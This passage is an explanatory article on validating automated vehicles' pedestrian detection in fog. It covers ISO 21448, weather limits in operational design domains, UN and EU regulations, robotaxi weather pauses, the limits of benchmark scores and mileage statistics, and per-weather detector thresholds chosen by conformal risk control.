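In ISO 21448 terms, the functional insufficiency is the detector's inability to recognise a person with so little contrast. The fog and the grey coat together are the triggering condition, and the hazardous behaviour is the car's failure to slow down. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the rest of the scene, since the same behaviour is harmless on an empty road.

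A functional insufficiency can also lie in the specification. With a delay of one second and firm braking, the car needs 46 metres to stop from 70 km/h, so even with a perfect detector it would have needed another metre. The engineers should have set a lower speed for such fog.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, depending on whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them:

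| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Fog with 300 m visibility, which the car has handled in tests | The grey coat at 100 m visibility, once a test has revealed the problem |
| Unknown | Fog at dusk, which nobody has tested but the car would handle | Fog lit red by brake lights, in which the detector would miss a cyclist and nobody has noticed |

Engineers reduce the known unsafe area by improving the system or restricting its use. They have to search for problems through analysis, tests and road driving to reduce the unknown unsafe area. They can't measure how much of this area remains, but it's probably a lot if new kinds of failure keep turning up. The standard requires manufacturers to set a criterion for acceptable risk but does not specify a numerical limit.

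### Turning "light fog" into metres

Restricting the car's use means writing weather limits into its operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a vocabulary for this and divides an ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and moving objects. The environmental conditions include wind, rain, snow and airborne particles such as fog, smoke and dust. They also include illumination, which covers day and night, the position of the sun and street lighting. Where possible, a limit should be a quantity, such as rainfall in millimetres per hour.

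"Light fog" is not a usable limit, because it could mean any visibility between about 100 and 1,000 metres. For a car, this range covers very different situations. Suppose a camera can recognise a pedestrian as long as 30% of the contrast remains. By the fog formula used for Foggy Cityscapes, this is the case up to about 40% of the visibility:

| Visibility | Detection distance | Highest speed at which the car can stop in time |
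|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 120 m | 125 km/h |
| 100 m | 40 m | 64 km/h |
| 50 m | 20 m | 40 km/h |

The 30% figure is invented, and a real network's limit would depend on the clothing and the background. But an engineer can test a rule such as "at most 60 km/h at 100 metres of visibility" in a fog chamber, and a regulator can check it.

The car then has to estimate the visibility, which is difficult. The nearest weather station may be kilometres away and miss fog that collects in hollows. Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from camera images alone, but their estimators failed to distinguish fog from other weather. A LiDAR could estimate the fog's density from its echoes, but the manufacturer would have to validate that estimate too, because the speed limit depends on it.

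### What the regulations require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN treaty record. The regulation lists bad weather among the unplanned events that require the system to ask the driver to take over. The system must also limit its speed to what its sensors can manage in the current conditions and continuously check their detection range. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which can end with a stop.

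The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a fixed area, which have no driver who could take over. Its term "operational safety" is close to SOTIF and explicitly includes missed detections and disturbances such as fog and sunlight. The system must recognise rain, snow, fog and light intensity, and anticipate when it will leave its ODD. At the boundary, it must stop in the safest possible place, ideally without braking harder than 4 m/s². It may drive on only after its self-checks or an operator has confirmed that the reason for stopping is gone.

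The manufacturer chooses the weather limits, so two approved vehicles may stop at very different densities of fog. One braking requirement is stricter because it applies "independently of environmental conditions". If someone moves into the vehicle's lane while it is closing in on them at 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a collision whenever more than 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres, remain before impact. The calculation assumes braking at 6 m/s², which is impossible on ice, so the vehicle would have to drive more slowly there or stay off icy roads. The requirement also applies only if the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The clause does not specify who or what must be able to see the person, so a manufacturer could argue that it excludes a pedestrian hidden by fog.

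These vehicles are still rare in Europe, partly because the EU allows only 1,500 registrations per type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step toward lifting this limit, but only for automated valet parking at no more than 30 km/h.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come as UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must describe the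 weather and lighting in which the system is meant to work and present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *ADS* (2026), from the vehicle-rule tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, lists simulation, track tests and road tests as sources of this evidence, followed by monitoring once the cars are in use.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. Some details that matter in bad weather are also unsettled. A British working paper from September 2026, collected by GlobalAutoRegs, is about what should happen after a car has left its ODD and stopped, such as whether the system must switch itself off. According to another paper in the collection, some requirements have no matching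 provision for assessing them. In the United States, NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance and will accept comments until at least July 2027.

### Robotaxis in bad weather

Robotaxi companies handle the worst weather mainly by not driving in it. In December 2025, Waymo, the largest American operator, paused its service in the San Francisco Bay Area during a flash flood warning. When Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, it told its first users that rides might be limited or unavailable in bad weather. To prepare for snow, Waymo has tested its cars in places with hard winters, including Michigan and upstate New York.

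Pausing service works well for a forecast storm, but not for fog that covers a few streets. In April 2023, five Waymo cars stopped in dense fog on a residential street in San Francisco and blocked traffic. The EU regulation calls for a car to stop when it reaches the limit of its ODD. But other drivers see a stopped car late in fog, which is a good reason to require cars to anticipate the limit and leave the road before reaching it.

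Pausing service in bad weather also complicates crash statistics. If a fleet stays in the depot during the 2% of hours with the worst weather, its crash record covers only the other 98%. A fair comparison with human drivers would also have to leave out their crashes in those hours.

### Why a benchmark score is not safety evidence

A safety case needs the probability that the car fails to react to a person in its path, which robustness benchmarks don't measure. Mahin and colleagues, for example, call a detector "highly robust" if its average mAP in fog, rain, snow and darkness is at least 90% of its mAP in clear weather. A detector could meet this threshold despite losing 40% of its mAP in darkness, if it lost none in fog, rain and snow.

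Even a per-frame miss rate for pedestrians in fog would not be enough for safety validation. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 30% of foggy frames, and the car has ten frames, a little under a second of video, in which to react. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If the detector misses the same 30% of pedestrians in every frame, the chance is 30%. A benchmark that scores each frame separately gives the same result in both cases, although one car would fail about 50,000 times as often as the other.

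In real driving, misses are probably closer to fully correlated than to independent from frame to frame, because neither the fog nor the pedestrian's coat changes much in a second. Even partial correlation can make it much more likely that a detector misses a pedestrian in every frame. If the detector never recognises one pedestrian in ten and independently misses each of the others in 22% of frames, the average miss rate is still about 30%, but the chance of missing a pedestrian in every frame is about 10%. Nearly all of that 10% comes from the pedestrians the detector never recognises.

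Average precision also doesn't account for how far away a missed object is or what missing it could lead to. If one detector misses a pedestrian on the pavement 80 metres away and another misses one who is crossing 20 metres ahead, both lose the same amount of recall. An engineer could measure the distance at which the car first recognises each pedestrian reliably, and count the encounters in which this distance is shorter than the stopping distance. This requires labelled video of approaches in fog of measured density, but most robustness benchmarks consist of separate images or score frames individually.

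### Three hundred million miles

The most direct evidence would be a long record of driving without a serious crash. If such crashes happen at random at a rate r per mile, the probability of having none in m miles is exp(−rm). To support a rate below r with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%, so

m = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

To show a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, slightly better than the death rate on American roads, the car has to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A single fatal crash along the way raises the requirement to about 474 million miles. The EU regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one per 310 million miles, which would take over 900 million miles without a death to support.

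If 1% of driving takes place in fog, collecting 300 million foggy miles requires driving 30 billion miles in all. A fleet of 1,500 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need 400 years. Long before then, the manufacturer would have replaced the software many times, and after each update the old miles might no longer count.

A manufacturer could avoid the problem by showing only that the overall crash rate is low enough, but that rate can be low even if the car performs very badly in fog. If the car is 50 times as dangerous in fog as elsewhere, and fog makes up 1% of its driving, its overall crash rate is only about 50% higher than its rate outside fog. The EU regulation could be read as allowing this approach because it describes its figure as aggregated, although it defines unreasonable risk by comparison with human drivers in comparable situations.

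### Needing fewer miles

Most miles, even in fog, contain nothing that tests the car, so scenario sampling skips them and concentrates on dangerous encounters. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once in every 100,000 foggy miles. To stay below one fatal crash per 100 million foggy miles, the car may fail in at most one of 1,000 such encounters, and 3,000 tests without a failure would support this with 95% confidence. This saves a great deal of driving, but the result depends on the assumed frequency. If pedestrians step out ten times as often, the same tests support only a limit of one fatal crash per 10 million foggy miles. The tests also have to resemble the real mix of clothing, speeds and fog densities, and they can include only the kinds of encounter that somebody has thought of, which excludes the unknown unsafe scenarios of ISO 21448.

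Running 3,000 ten-minute tests on a track would take 500 hours, which is feasible. A track test uses the real sensors and brakes, and other laboratories can repeat it, as with the night tests in the American braking standard FMVSS 127. However, its results apply to real roads only if a dummy in artificial fog is as hard to detect as a person in natural fog. Repeating the test 3,000 times with the same dummy and the same fog would also provide little extra evidence, because the results would be almost perfectly correlated.

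Simulation can vary everything and costs little per run, but it assumes that simulated sensor data cause the same errors in the network as real data. This assumption can fail badly. Porav and colleagues' retrained network performed far better with simulated water drops than with real ones. Artificial corruptions rank networks in roughly the right order, but this is of little help for a safety case, which needs the size of the performance loss. The EU regulation accepts simulation but requires an assessment of its credibility. It is sensible to repeat some of the simulated tests on a track and on real roads, and to trust the simulator only in conditions where the results agree.

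Another approach is to count near misses, which are far more common than crashes. A European Commission paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs tested this on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, and the time left before a collision scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These measures may work less well for a car in fog, because the car can record a near miss only if it detects the other road user. Taylor and colleagues write of missed detections that "a miss leaves no trace at run time". A car that passes a metre from an undetected pedestrian records no near miss, unless another sensor or a later review of the recording reveals the person.

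### A threshold for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues proposed in November 2026 to set the detector's confidence threshold separately for each kind of weather, with a statistical bound on the share of objects it misses. They leave the detector, YOLOv8x, unchanged and use conformal risk control, a method that chooses a setting from labelled examples. For each kind of weather, they take n calibration images and calculate

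adjusted miss rate = n/(n + 1) × measured miss rate + 1/(n + 1)

They then choose the highest threshold at which the adjusted rate is at most 20%. Because of the correction, the measured miss rate has to be lower when there are fewer images. It can be up to 19.4% with 128 images, 12% with ten, and 0% with four.

On DAWN's photographs of fog, rain, snow and sand, the separate thresholds worked as intended. The detector missed about 19% of the objects in new images in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all four conditions, it missed 25% of the objects in fog. At night on BDD100K, meeting the same bound on misses produces dozens of false alarms per image, which is too many for a car even if a tracker could discard most of them.

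The bound holds only for the average over images, so a detector that finds every object in four images and none in the fifth meets it. It also assumes that new images come from the same mix of conditions as the calibration images, and fog denser than any in those images breaks this assumption. The car also has to identify the weather it is in, and fog is difficult to recognise. No threshold can recover an object for which the detector outputs no box. This was the case for 11% to 18% of objects, so a bound of 10% would have been impossible.

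Taylor and colleagues' own later tests also weaken the case for separate thresholds. They put a price on errors by choosing how many false alarms, λ, they would accept to avoid one miss. Measured by this combined cost, separate thresholds were between 2% better and 3% worse than a single one. They now propose to estimate for each box the probability p that it contains a real object, and to keep the box if

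p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the car keeps every box with a probability of at least 9.1%. This rule needs no weather label and makes the trade-off explicit, which is an improvement on a threshold chosen for clear weather. But the probabilities come from a model fitted to BDD100K, which contains hardly any fog. In DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes assigned probabilities near 9.1% were real, so the rule discards some boxes that it should keep. The bound on misses for this version is still planned.

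The larger problem for a safety case is that the method counts objects in single images. The same mathematics could bound the share of encounters in which the car notices a pedestrian too late. But to keep that bound at or below 1 in 1,000, the term 1/(n + 1) alone requires at least 999 recorded encounters in each kind of weather, even if the car notices the pedestrian in time in all of them.
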